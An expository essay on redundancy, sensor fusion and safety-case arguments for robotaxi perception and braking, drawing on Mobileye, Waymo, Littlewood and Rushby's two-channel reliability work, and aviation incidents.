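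That condition is easiest to break in the guardian, which has to perceive the road for itself to judge a proposed lane. If it used the same camera as the primary and accepted 60% of the primary's wrong lanes, the car would follow at least 600 wrong lanes in a million, however good the fallback was. Two sensor channels also cannot fill three roles independently. If radar and lidar together serve as both guardian and fallback, one error in their shared picture could make the guardian reject a good lane and the fallback supply a bad one. Using radar for one role and lidar for the other, as in the braking example, avoids this but leaves each role with less information.

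### Testing the claim about validation

Mobileye also claims that separate channels make a car much quicker to validate. Its *True Redundancy* says validation requires tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensors first. The company's 2020 post put the figure for the merged system at millions of hours, so the size of the saving is uncertain even by Mobileye's own figures.

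Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* starts from American driving figures of 3.2 trillion miles and 6 million injury accidents a year. At an assumed average of 10 miles an hour, that is about one injury accident every 50,000 hours. If perception has to be 1,000 times better, it can have only one dangerous failure in 50 million hours. Showing this directly with 95% confidence takes about 150 million hours without a failure. If two channels fail independently, each can fail once in about 7,100 hours, the square root of 50 million, and showing that takes about 21,000 failure-free hours per channel.

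The arithmetic is right, but it depends on Mobileye's premise that the probability of both channels missing an object is the product of their individual probabilities. In the next table, each channel still has one failure in 7,100 hours, and only the correlation between their failures changes.

| Correlation ρ | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 million hours |
| 0.001 | 6.2 million hours |
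| 0.01 | 700,000 hours |
| 0.1 | 71,000 hours |
| 0.25 | 28,000 hours |

The lowest correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues reached by giving networks different views was 0.25. At that level, the car would have dangerous perception failures more often than human drivers have injury accidents. The correlation between camera and lidar is probably lower, but proving that it is low enough would again take about as long as testing the whole car.

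Separate channels do make some of the work easier. Mobileye can check its detectors offline on data from customers' driver-assistance systems, collected over billions of miles, though this probably helps the camera channel most. Engineers can also find many errors without human labels by searching the recordings for places where the two channels' complete models of the same street disagree. Neither method reveals the cases in which both channels are wrong, which are the cases the claim is about.

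### Early and late fusion

Mobileye's design uses late fusion, in which separate systems reach their own conclusions and a rule combines them. In early fusion, one network takes the data from all the sensors and produces a single conclusion.

Early fusion can be more accurate than late fusion because it can combine weak evidence from different sensors. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a dark patch ahead is a pedestrian. The camera image is 20 times as likely if someone is there as if nobody is, which raises the chance to 17%. A few lidar points provide equally strong evidence and, on their own, would also raise the chance from 1% to 17%. If each channel reports a pedestrian only above 50%, both report an empty road, and no voting rule can detect the pedestrian. A network that receives both sensors' data can reach 80%, assuming that the sensors err independently. Late fusion can recover part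 of this advantage if the channels pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions.

Systems that reach separate conclusions can also disagree in ways that don't matter. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several driving architectures, including one whose main and safety perception systems are built differently. Many small disagreements between the two could each switch the car to its fallback and stop it.

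With early fusion, three kinds of sensor feed one set of learned parameters. A flaw in training can therefore affect how the system uses all of them, and there is no independent result to check its output against. In Mobileye's terms, such sensors are complementary but not redundant.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz add that a merged network may never learn to use its most difficult sensor well. Their toy example has three sensors with independent errors at a rate of ε. Two of them, standing for radar and lidar, are easy to interpret, while the third, the camera, gives the answer only through a complicated pattern. The network first learns to read an easy sensor, which is right in all but a fraction ε of cases. After that, few training examples help it learn the camera's pattern. With only the easy sensors, the error stays at ε, because the network has no way to determine which is right when they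 disagree. Reducing the error further takes about 1/ε times as long as learning the camera by itself, or about 1,000 times as long if ε is one in 1,000. Three networks trained separately, with a majority vote, easily bring the error down to order ε².

The example shows a real mechanism, but its designers sell late fusion and constructed the example so that errors are independent. Developers can also train the camera part of a merged network first, or hide some sensors during training so that the network must work without them. The same training would weaken Shashua's further claim, on Mobileye's site, that a car with early fusion must stop driving immediately when a sensor system fails. Developers can test how well the network works after a failure by switching off one sensor at a time and counting what it misses.

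The two approaches can be combined. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), the main perception path uses AI models and a voter, while a separate path without AI serves as a fallback. The robotaxi could use one merged network for ordinary driving and a small lidar or radar channel that can only brake, which would keep most of the accuracy and some of the independence. The collision-avoidance systems on Waymo's 2020 list appear to serve this purpose.

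### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end model extends early fusion to the whole driving task. In its purest form, it produces no list of objects for a checker to inspect.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that combines end-to-end training with intermediate outputs that other software can check. A sensor fusion encoder merges camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Engineers can train all of these components together, using errors in the final path to correct perception as well. The model still produces explicit objects and road features, which other software can read and test.

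A separate layer then checks every proposed path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer enforces limits based on physics and traffic law, and is itself partly AI. Waymo calls it independent, but in the 2025 description, the main model's decoder produces both the paths and signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, it would miss whatever the encoder misses, though it would still catch a path that cuts across a visible kerb.

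Checks of this second kind can help a lot. *SafetyNet* (2021) put a rule-based layer over a learned planner. The layer replaced any path that would leave the road, hit a vehicle at its predicted position or require impossible steering. In simulation, collisions fell by 95% and close calls by 40%, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5%, which in a city means more cars hesitating at junctions.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that Waymo's vision-language component resembles Tesla's and the British company Wayve's systems, as those companies describe them. The encoder that merges the sensor data makes Waymo's model a hybrid. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says that even the best models still hallucinate and that competitors' growing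 reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

Mobileye objects to pure end-to-end driving because a model that imitates people learns common behaviour rather than correct behaviour. Most drivers roll through stop signs, for example, so the model learns to do the same. Yet Mobileye's system includes an output that goes directly from sensors to control commands. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider this acceptable as one redundant component that may fail fairly often. This seems a sensible use for a model that nobody can inspect.

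### Are cameras enough?

The argument against relying on cameras alone is that some conditions affect all of them at once. Several cameras with overlapping views protect against a broken unit or a dirty lens, but a low sun shines into every camera that faces it. Waymo argues that lidar adds precise geometry and that radar tracks speed through rain, fog and dust. Its 200 million miles are evidence that a car with all three kinds of sensor can work. Waymo claims that these miles have also settled the debate, but it has no comparable fleet that drives on cameras alone, so whether such a car could work remains an open question.

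Supporters of camera-only cars have three main arguments. The first, made by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, is that when lidar or radar contradicts the cameras, the car has to guess which is right, and that this makes it less safe. Disagreement between sensors does cause needless stops, as *The Safety Shell* found. But without a second sensor, the cameras still make mistakes and the car gets no warning of them.

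Cost is a better argument. Even Mobileye, which uses lidar, accepts that lidar-centred designs are harder to deploy widely because of their price. Money saved on sensors can also pay for better cameras, more training data or a larger network. The third argument is that one very well-trained model may outperform two weaker ones, which can easily be true of networks that share a camera. This argument is weaker when the pedestrian doesn't appear in the image, since training can't restore what the camera did not record.

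A camera-only car can still be safe in such conditions if it detects them and slows down, but it is dangerous if it overestimates how far it can see. Suppose it can reliably detect a person only 20 metres ahead in fog. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it can stop in time from 13.8 m/s on a dry road, or from 11.5 m/s if wet brakes slow it at only 4 m/s². One benefit of lidar and radar is therefore that the car can keep driving at a useful speed.

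In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while the company's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, was in use. One crash killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. Opening the investigation did not establish that cameras were to blame. The cars also had drivers who were supposed to be watching the road and who faced the same conditions.

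### What crash rates can and cannot settle

By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities, depending on how severe a crash has to be to count (Tsui, 2026, *ML at Waymo*). The figures cover more than 170 million miles without a human driver, up to December 2025. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, point out that human statistics include many illegal and careless drivers, so beating the average is a lower standard than it sounds.

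These figures describe the whole service. Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in their sensors, but also in their detailed maps, path checker, remote assistants and the roads they drive on. Tesla's published crash figures mostly concern cars with a supervising driver, who prevents some crashes that the system would have caused. If Waymo's crash rate were lower, any of these differences could have contributed, so comparing the two fleets would not isolate the benefit of lidar.

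Sensors may also account for a small share of the remaining risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) simulated cars that could fail either to detect a hazard or to respond properly to one they detected. Under its assumptions, accidents depended mainly on wrong responses to hazards that the car had detected correctly and in time, at rates between one in a million and one in 100,000. Changing the other parameters made almost no difference. This result follows from the model's assumption that perception failures are rare, so it is weak evidence about a real car in fog. But it shows how a second sensor could work perfectly and still barely change a fleet's crash rate.

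Isolating the effect would require comparing two fleets that differ only in their sensors. Suppose the camera-only fleet has one injury crash per million miles, and lidar prevents one in ten of these crashes. Each fleet would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's total grew by roughly 50 million miles in the first three months of 2026. At that pace, driving 1.5 billion miles would take more than seven years.

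Developers can learn more, and sooner, by counting missed objects instead of crashes. They can record drives with every sensor, train one perception system on the camera data and another on all the data, and compare what each misses on the same streets at night, in fog and facing a low sun. This would show in which conditions cameras need to be supplemented by other sensors, though not how many crashes lidar prevents.

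## Building the safety argument

Before a car carries passengers, its developer has to argue that it is safe enough. The developer cannot drive it for seven years to find out whether a second sensor or a checker was worth having, so the argument has to combine smaller pieces of evidence, and a regulator has to be able to find the weak pieces. How much redundancy adds to the argument depends on what the developer can show about each part.

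### One braking claim and its parts

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) produced argument templates for Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory. The templates break a large claim about a system into smaller ones that evidence can support directly. The argument may also need a side claim explaining why the smaller claims justify the larger one.

Suppose an AI in the robotaxi decides when to brake. A checker compares each decision with the stopping distance, using obstacles that a separate lidar program finds. If the checker rejects a decision, a switch hands control to an emergency braking program. A demand is a situation where the car will hit something unless it brakes. The developer claims that the car fails to brake in time on no more than 30 demands in a million, and supports this with six smaller claims. All the figures are invented.

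| Sub-claim | Failures per million demands | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 | 1,000 before the checker acts | Tests on demands drawn at random from real driving |
| The checker catches 99% of those failures | 10 | Fault injection; replays of real failures |
| One cause rarely defeats both | 2 | Common-cause analysis; logged disagreements |
| The switch works 999 times in 1,000 | 1 | Fault injection; regular tests for latent faults |
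| The fallback stops the car 999 times in 1,000 | 1 | Braking tests on dry, wet and worn surfaces |
| At most 1 demand in 10,000 occurs outside the operational design domain without the car noticing | 10 | Weather and location logs; tests of the detector that watches for these conditions |

The last row assumes that the AI and the checker both fail on a tenth of the demands outside the stated conditions. The total is 24 in a million, so the top claim holds if all six smaller claims do. A perfect checker would still leave 14 in a million, mostly from driving in conditions the car wasn't designed for.

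The step from six claims to one needs a side claim that nothing else can prevent the car from braking. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends making every such step deductive, meaning that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one if they are true. Where that is impossible, it recommends that developers mark the gap. In this example, someone looking for gaps might notice that the AI and the fallback use the same brakes. A brake failure would defeat both, so it belongs in the third row as well as the fifth.

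The argument also needs evidence of how often demands occur, because the failure rate is per demand and the accident rate for human drivers is per hour. If the car meets ten such demands an hour, 24 failures in a million demands means one failure about every 4,200 hours. The earlier estimate for American drivers was one injury accident about every 50,000 hours. If the car meets one demand every ten hours, the same failure rate means one failure about every 417,000 hours.

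### What the evidence can support

If the AI handles 3,000 demands in a row without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider such testing feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. But testers have to choose the demands at random from the conditions the car will meet, reproduce those conditions accurately and judge every result correctly. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that the usual ways of benchmarking AI do not meet this standard.

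Evidence is useful only if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. *Assurance 2.0* recommends measuring this, for example with a formula by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

weight = [P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)] ÷ [P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false)]

Suppose the developer claims one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, and a critic suspects one in 1,000. The probability of completing a 100-hour test without a failure is 99% if the developer is right and 90% if the critic is. The weight of this evidence, calculated as the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum, is about 0.05, so the test is almost useless for deciding between the two rates. For 3,000 hours without a failure, the probabilities are 74% and 5%, and the weight is 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby do not think most arguments need these numbers, but even a rough comparison would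 show that the shorter test is weak evidence.

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and recording how the system responds. Engineers can delete a pedestrian from the AI's list of objects, delay its output by half a second, freeze a sensor reading or cut one power supply. The method works best for the switch and the fallback, because their faults are mostly known in advance. It gives weaker evidence of the checker's coverage, because nobody knows all the ways a network can be wrong. If 95% of real failures resemble the injected ones and the checker catches 99% of those, but only half of the rest, it misses 3.45% of failures instead of 1%. That would add about 25 failures in a million and make the top claim false.

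Logged disagreements between the channels help fill this gap. Suppose that in a year of driving, the AI and the lidar program both detect the same million pedestrians, the lidar program alone detects another 1,000, and the AI alone detects another 2,000. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about two pedestrians (1,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000).

Now suppose half of each channel's misses occurred on unlit roads, where both channels detected only 10,000 pedestrians. The same calculation for those roads gives 500 × 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 50 people. The logs now show a shared weakness that the overall figure hid. They cannot rule out others, since pedestrians in dark clothes may be even harder to detect on unlit roads. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise think that developers can detect signs of dependence and justify modest confidence in independence, but cannot validate independence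 itself.

Developers can find some of the joint misses by working backwards from later detections. If both channels first detect a pedestrian at 15 metres, the recording shows where that person was when the car was 40 metres away and neither channel reported anyone. This method doesn't help with people the car never detected.

After release, the same logs can show whether the argument still holds. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means a supporting claim may be false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, and if the whole fleet does, the design or the argument is probably wrong. For the robotaxi, the number of times the checker intervenes per 1,000 demands would be a good indicator of the AI's failure rate.

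### A checker simple enough to be perfect

The 99% coverage claim is hard to support because it depends on which failures the AI produces. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid this difficulty when a channel is so simple that it may have no relevant flaws. One of them had encountered the problem in the early 1990s while assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of them were correct. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor.

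Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. The braking example has the same structure as the reactor if "checker" means the whole second channel, including its lidar program, switch and emergency braking. Let p_A be the probability that the AI fails on a demand and p_B the probability that the checker is imperfect.

1. The car fails to brake only if the AI fails and the checker fails too.
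2. A perfect checker never fails, so the car can fail only if the AI fails and the checker is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect checker, namely that it fails every time the AI does. The probability that the car fails is then at most the probability that the AI fails and the checker is imperfect.
4. If p_A is known, learning that the checker has a flaw somewhere does not change the probability that the AI will fail on the next demand. The probability of both is therefore the product.

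P(car fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If an AI fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the checker is imperfect, the limit on the system's failure probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

This calculation multiplies the AI's probability of failure by the probability that the checker is flawed. The correlation experiments discredited multiplying two channels' failure probabilities, because hard demands affect both channels. That objection does not apply here, because whether the checker has a flaw does not vary from one demand to the next. The derivation also assumes that a flawed checker fails on every demand where the AI fails.

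A checker that fails on 1% of demands is easy to confuse with one that has a 1% chance of containing any flaw. In the first case, the checker could fail every time the AI does, so the car's failure probability could be as high as 10⁻³. In the second case, the limit of 10⁻⁵ holds whatever the flaw is.

But 10⁻⁵ is an average over possible checkers, and the developer builds only one. In 99 of 100 such projects, the car would never fail in this way, and in the remaining one it might fail on as many as 1 demand in 1,000. Every car in the fleet has the same checker, so adding cars does not average out the risk. The result can justify releasing the car, but the developer still needs logs to detect the bad case early.

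### Linked doubts about the two numbers

Nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and a single reason for doubt can apply to both. If the AI fails more often than expected in tests, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the braking requirement. They should then have less confidence in the checker too.

Suppose assessors are 90% sure that the developers understood the requirement. They estimate p_A at 0.0005 and p_B at 0.005 if the developers understood it, and 0.0055 and 0.055 if the developers misunderstood it.

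| | p_A | p_B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement understood (90%) | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0000025 |
| Requirement misunderstood (10%) | 0.0055 | 0.055 | 0.0003025 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000325 |

The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the products is 3.25 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times the product of the averages. Almost all of it comes from the case where the developers misunderstood the requirement.

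Littlewood and Rushby handle this by assigning a probability C to faults common to both channels and assuming that the system always fails if such a fault exists. The limit becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common causes in British civil nuclear systems. With the earlier values, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would cut their product to 10⁻⁸ but leave the total near 10⁻⁵. Once the product is well below C, a developer gains more from checking what the channels share than from improving either one.

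Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻³ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻², they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵. The rule holds regardless of how the doubts are related, but it does not limit how high the failure probability could be within the remaining 15% of doubt.

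### Why a learned checker rarely qualifies

The strongest evidence that a channel is perfect is a precise specification of the critical property and a proof that the code meets it. Testing adds to this evidence only if it finds no failures. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and the developer then has to replace the channel. For software that developers have analysed thoroughly, Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B, the probability that the channel is imperfect, between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible.

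Most learned checkers do not meet this condition. A network that recognises 99.9% of pedestrians in a test is known to be imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the formula shows no safety benefit from including it. Even if the network had made no mistakes, its developers could not prove it correct, because they would lack a complete specification to check it against. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability may be tiny rather than zero. A typical pedestrian detector fails too often to meet even this weaker condition.

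A learned checker can still improve safety, but the developer has to measure its coverage.

The code of the stopping-distance check may well be perfect, but a claim that the whole check is perfect also has to cover the sensor and the program that finds obstacles. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a sign a monitor relies on may be accurate in some situations and misleading in others, so its accuracy must be described by a failure rate rather than as perfect or imperfect. A developer could fairly claim that the arithmetic is probably perfect and then add a separate failure rate for the lidar data.

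### Guarding the AI or assuring it

In their report on dependability, revised in 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches. The dependability approach is to trust the AI as little as possible and rely on guards, their word for checkers and backups. The trustworthiness approach is to seek evidence about the AI itself, from its training, testing and internal safeguards. They favour the first because nobody understands a large network well enough to support strong safety claims about it, but they accept that real systems combine the two.

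*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) contrasts "safe use of AI" with "safe AI". It calls aligning opaque models an intractable problem and urges regulators to assess complete systems. This advice suits the robotaxi, since the same pedestrian detector might be safe in a slow shuttle but dangerous in a car on a motorway.

The report on dependability compares several arrangements by which part can support a strong claim.

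| Arrangement | What can support a strong claim |
|---|---|
| AI alone | Nothing |
| AI with a backup that uses no AI | The backup, for the hazards it covers |
| AI with a checker that reads the AI's own picture of the road | Nothing, because the picture may be wrong |
| Two different AI perception systems that feed one picture, with a checker | Nothing, though the diversity supports a weak claim |
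| The previous arrangement plus a backup that uses no AI | The backup; the other layers reduce how often it has to act |

The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), one of the best-known methods for building a safety argument for a machine learning component. It guides developers through six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers collect evidence and fit it into an argument pattern.

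For the braking function, developers would begin with the requirement that the car stop for anyone in its path. From this they would derive requirements for the detector, such as how far away it must find a pedestrian, how accurately it must locate them, and in what light and weather. They would then have to show that the data cover those conditions and that the labels are accurate. Finally, they would run separate tests on data the training team has not used. This process could reveal a missing group, such as people in wheelchairs, at the data stage, long before a checker had to deal with it.

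York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole machine. Developers examine where it will operate, which situations are hazardous, how it should respond to failures and what happens if it leaves its intended operating conditions. An AMLAS argument about the detector supports one part of the SACE argument about the car.

AMLAS derives its requirements from the hazards of a particular system, which addresses Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism that work on trustworthy AI often neglects realistic hazards. It doesn't address their main criticism. Careful work on data and testing might support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 demands, but it cannot show that a large network will fail only once in a billion hours. An AMLAS argument therefore supports the first row of the braking table well, but on its own it is weak support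 for the top claim.

### Why perception forces a mixture

Some systems can be safe with very little trust in their AI. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone and a conventional autopilot can turn it back, without either having to recognise anything.

An autonomous car has to locate the people around it, and the best systems for doing this are learned. The danger of relying on their output was clear in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A checker that predicted collisions from the same tracking data could have approved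 the car's path for several seconds.

A backup without AI avoids this problem but covers fewer hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American crash data with 37 categories of accident, only some of which are forward collisions. They also cite tests in which current automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end crashes but not at all against cars crossing at a junction.

Suppose the AI fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and a possibly perfect backup with p_B of 1% covers 60% of demands. The risk is then:

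0.6 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² + 0.4 × 10⁻³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁴

Almost 99% of this comes from demands the backup does not cover. Making the backup ten times better would barely change the total, while making the AI ten times better would cut it to about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. The developer therefore needs a guard wherever one will work, and York-style evidence about the AI for the hazards that no simple guard covers. A learned checker can help with those hazards, but it also requires evidence.

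Evidence about the AI can more easily support a modest claim than an ambitious one. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues thought a developer could plausibly claim that its system detects 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. Detectors have improved since then, but the form of the claim is still useful because it names a task and a condition, so a tester can try to disprove it.

### What an update does to the argument

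A retrained AI is a different component, and evidence about the old one may no longer apply. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case in *Assurance 2.0*. Developers had validated a test oracle, the means of judging whether each test result is correct, against the previous version of a system. The requirements had since changed "a little". They conclude that the old evidence has no value unless the developers know which parts of the oracle the change affected. This is strict, but developers can recover some of the value by showing which requirements and parts stayed the same.

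| What changed | What the developer has to show again |
|---|---|
| The AI's training | Its failure rate, the checker's coverage and the joint failures |
| The checker's code | Every claim about the checker, including any proof |
| A sensor or its position | The failure rate, the coverage and the common causes |
| The city or season | The failure rate, the coverage and the operating conditions |
| The brakes or tyres | The fallback, and the braking figure that the checker uses |

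A possibly perfect checker is especially useful when the AI is retrained. An ordinary checker's coverage can fall when the AI changes, but a checker with no flaws catches every failure of both the old and new versions. After retraining, the developer has to measure p_A again but can keep p_B, provided that the checker, its sensors and its operating conditions are the same.

Retesting requires both recorded and fresh demands. Replaying old recordings shows which situations the new version handles worse than the old one did. It cannot give a fair failure rate, because the developers may have used the same recordings to improve the AI. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 again, they need at least 3,000 fresh demands without a failure. For a company that retrains its model every week, this requirement may be the main limit on how often it can release a new version.

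Experience on the road can reduce the testing needed, but only under conditions that AI systems rarely meet. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if assessors are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, a period without failures supports a prediction of no failures for about ten times as long. After 10,000 hours of failure-free tests, they could release a few vehicles that will together drive 100,000 hours in the first year, then use that year's experience to justify the next. The initial confidence has to come from understanding the design, and we lack that understanding for large neural networks. After each update, past experience may also no longer predict future performance.

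### Four weak arguments and how to expose them

People who build a safety argument want it to succeed, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* recommends deliberately searching for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be wrong or its support inadequate. The developer should write each one down and either answer it or change the design. Automated tools leave much of this work to people, who had to do it for about half of the claims in the arguments SafeDSE generated.

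The miss rates of an AI and its checker can be multiplied only if the checker performs as well on the AI's failures as it does overall. If the AI misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the checker misses 1 in 100, multiplying the rates gives 1 in 100,000 missed by both. But the checker's rate comes from all pedestrians, and those the AI misses are harder to detect. If the checker misses 30% of that group, both miss 30 in 100,000. A safety argument therefore needs the checker's results on the AI's own failures.

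Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time, but they then ask for evidence that the sensors are independent. If all five sensors are wrong about the same 8% of objects, no vote can be right more than 92% of the time.

Two detectors trained on the same labelled pictures can share errors, so they are not fully separate even if they come from different teams and run on different processors. A reviewer can ask what single mistake would make both wrong. For example, if the annotators labelled people on scooters as vehicles, both detectors would learn the error, and it would count as correct on a test set labelled by the same annotators.

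The same question applies to the evidence. If the AI's failure rate and the checker's coverage both come from one simulator, and it simulates rain poorly, both figures will be wrong. The developer can use a second source of data or test results, or accept the dependence and raise the allowance for common causes. Bloomfield and colleagues list both options, though accepting the dependence is often more honest.

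An argument that the checker catches 99% of failures leaves out the harm it causes by braking when it should not. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the risk from missed hazards to the risk from needless stops, weighting each by the harm it does. Suppose a needless emergency stop does 1 unit of harm and a missed hazard does 100. An AI that causes one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours then has a risk of 0.1 units per hour. A checker that catches 99% of these failures reduces that risk to 0.001 but adds the risk from its own needless stops. The car is safer overall only if those stops happen less than about once in ten hours.

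A false intervention can be dangerous, as it was on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. While the pilots were struggling to recover from a series of stalls, a monitor treated real roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the flight displays. The monitor's code worked as its designers had specified, so a claim that the code was perfect would have held up despite the flaw. Considering the obvious counter-argument, that an aircraft in trouble might really roll that fast, would have exposed it.

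Suppressing false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false warnings. The rule made the alarm depend on the computers it was supposed to back up.

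A safety argument should not give credit for a person catching failures until someone has measured how often people do so in the time available. For example, a developer whose car fails on 1 demand in 100,000 might claim a rate of 1 in a million by assuming that a safety driver will catch 90% of these failures. If nobody has measured how often drivers notice this failure and brake in time, the developer should claim only 1 in 100,000.

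Even trained operators with correct information can fail as a backup. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the crash of British Midland Flight 92 at Kegworth, England, in January 1989. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew that cabin air came from the right engine in earlier versions of the aircraft, so they shut that engine down, although several instruments correctly indicated the left. The left engine then failed and 47 people died. A safety argument that relied on the pilots as a backup would have needed evidence that they could identify the faulty engine under those conditions, and a simulator test with smoke in the cabin might have shown that they could not.
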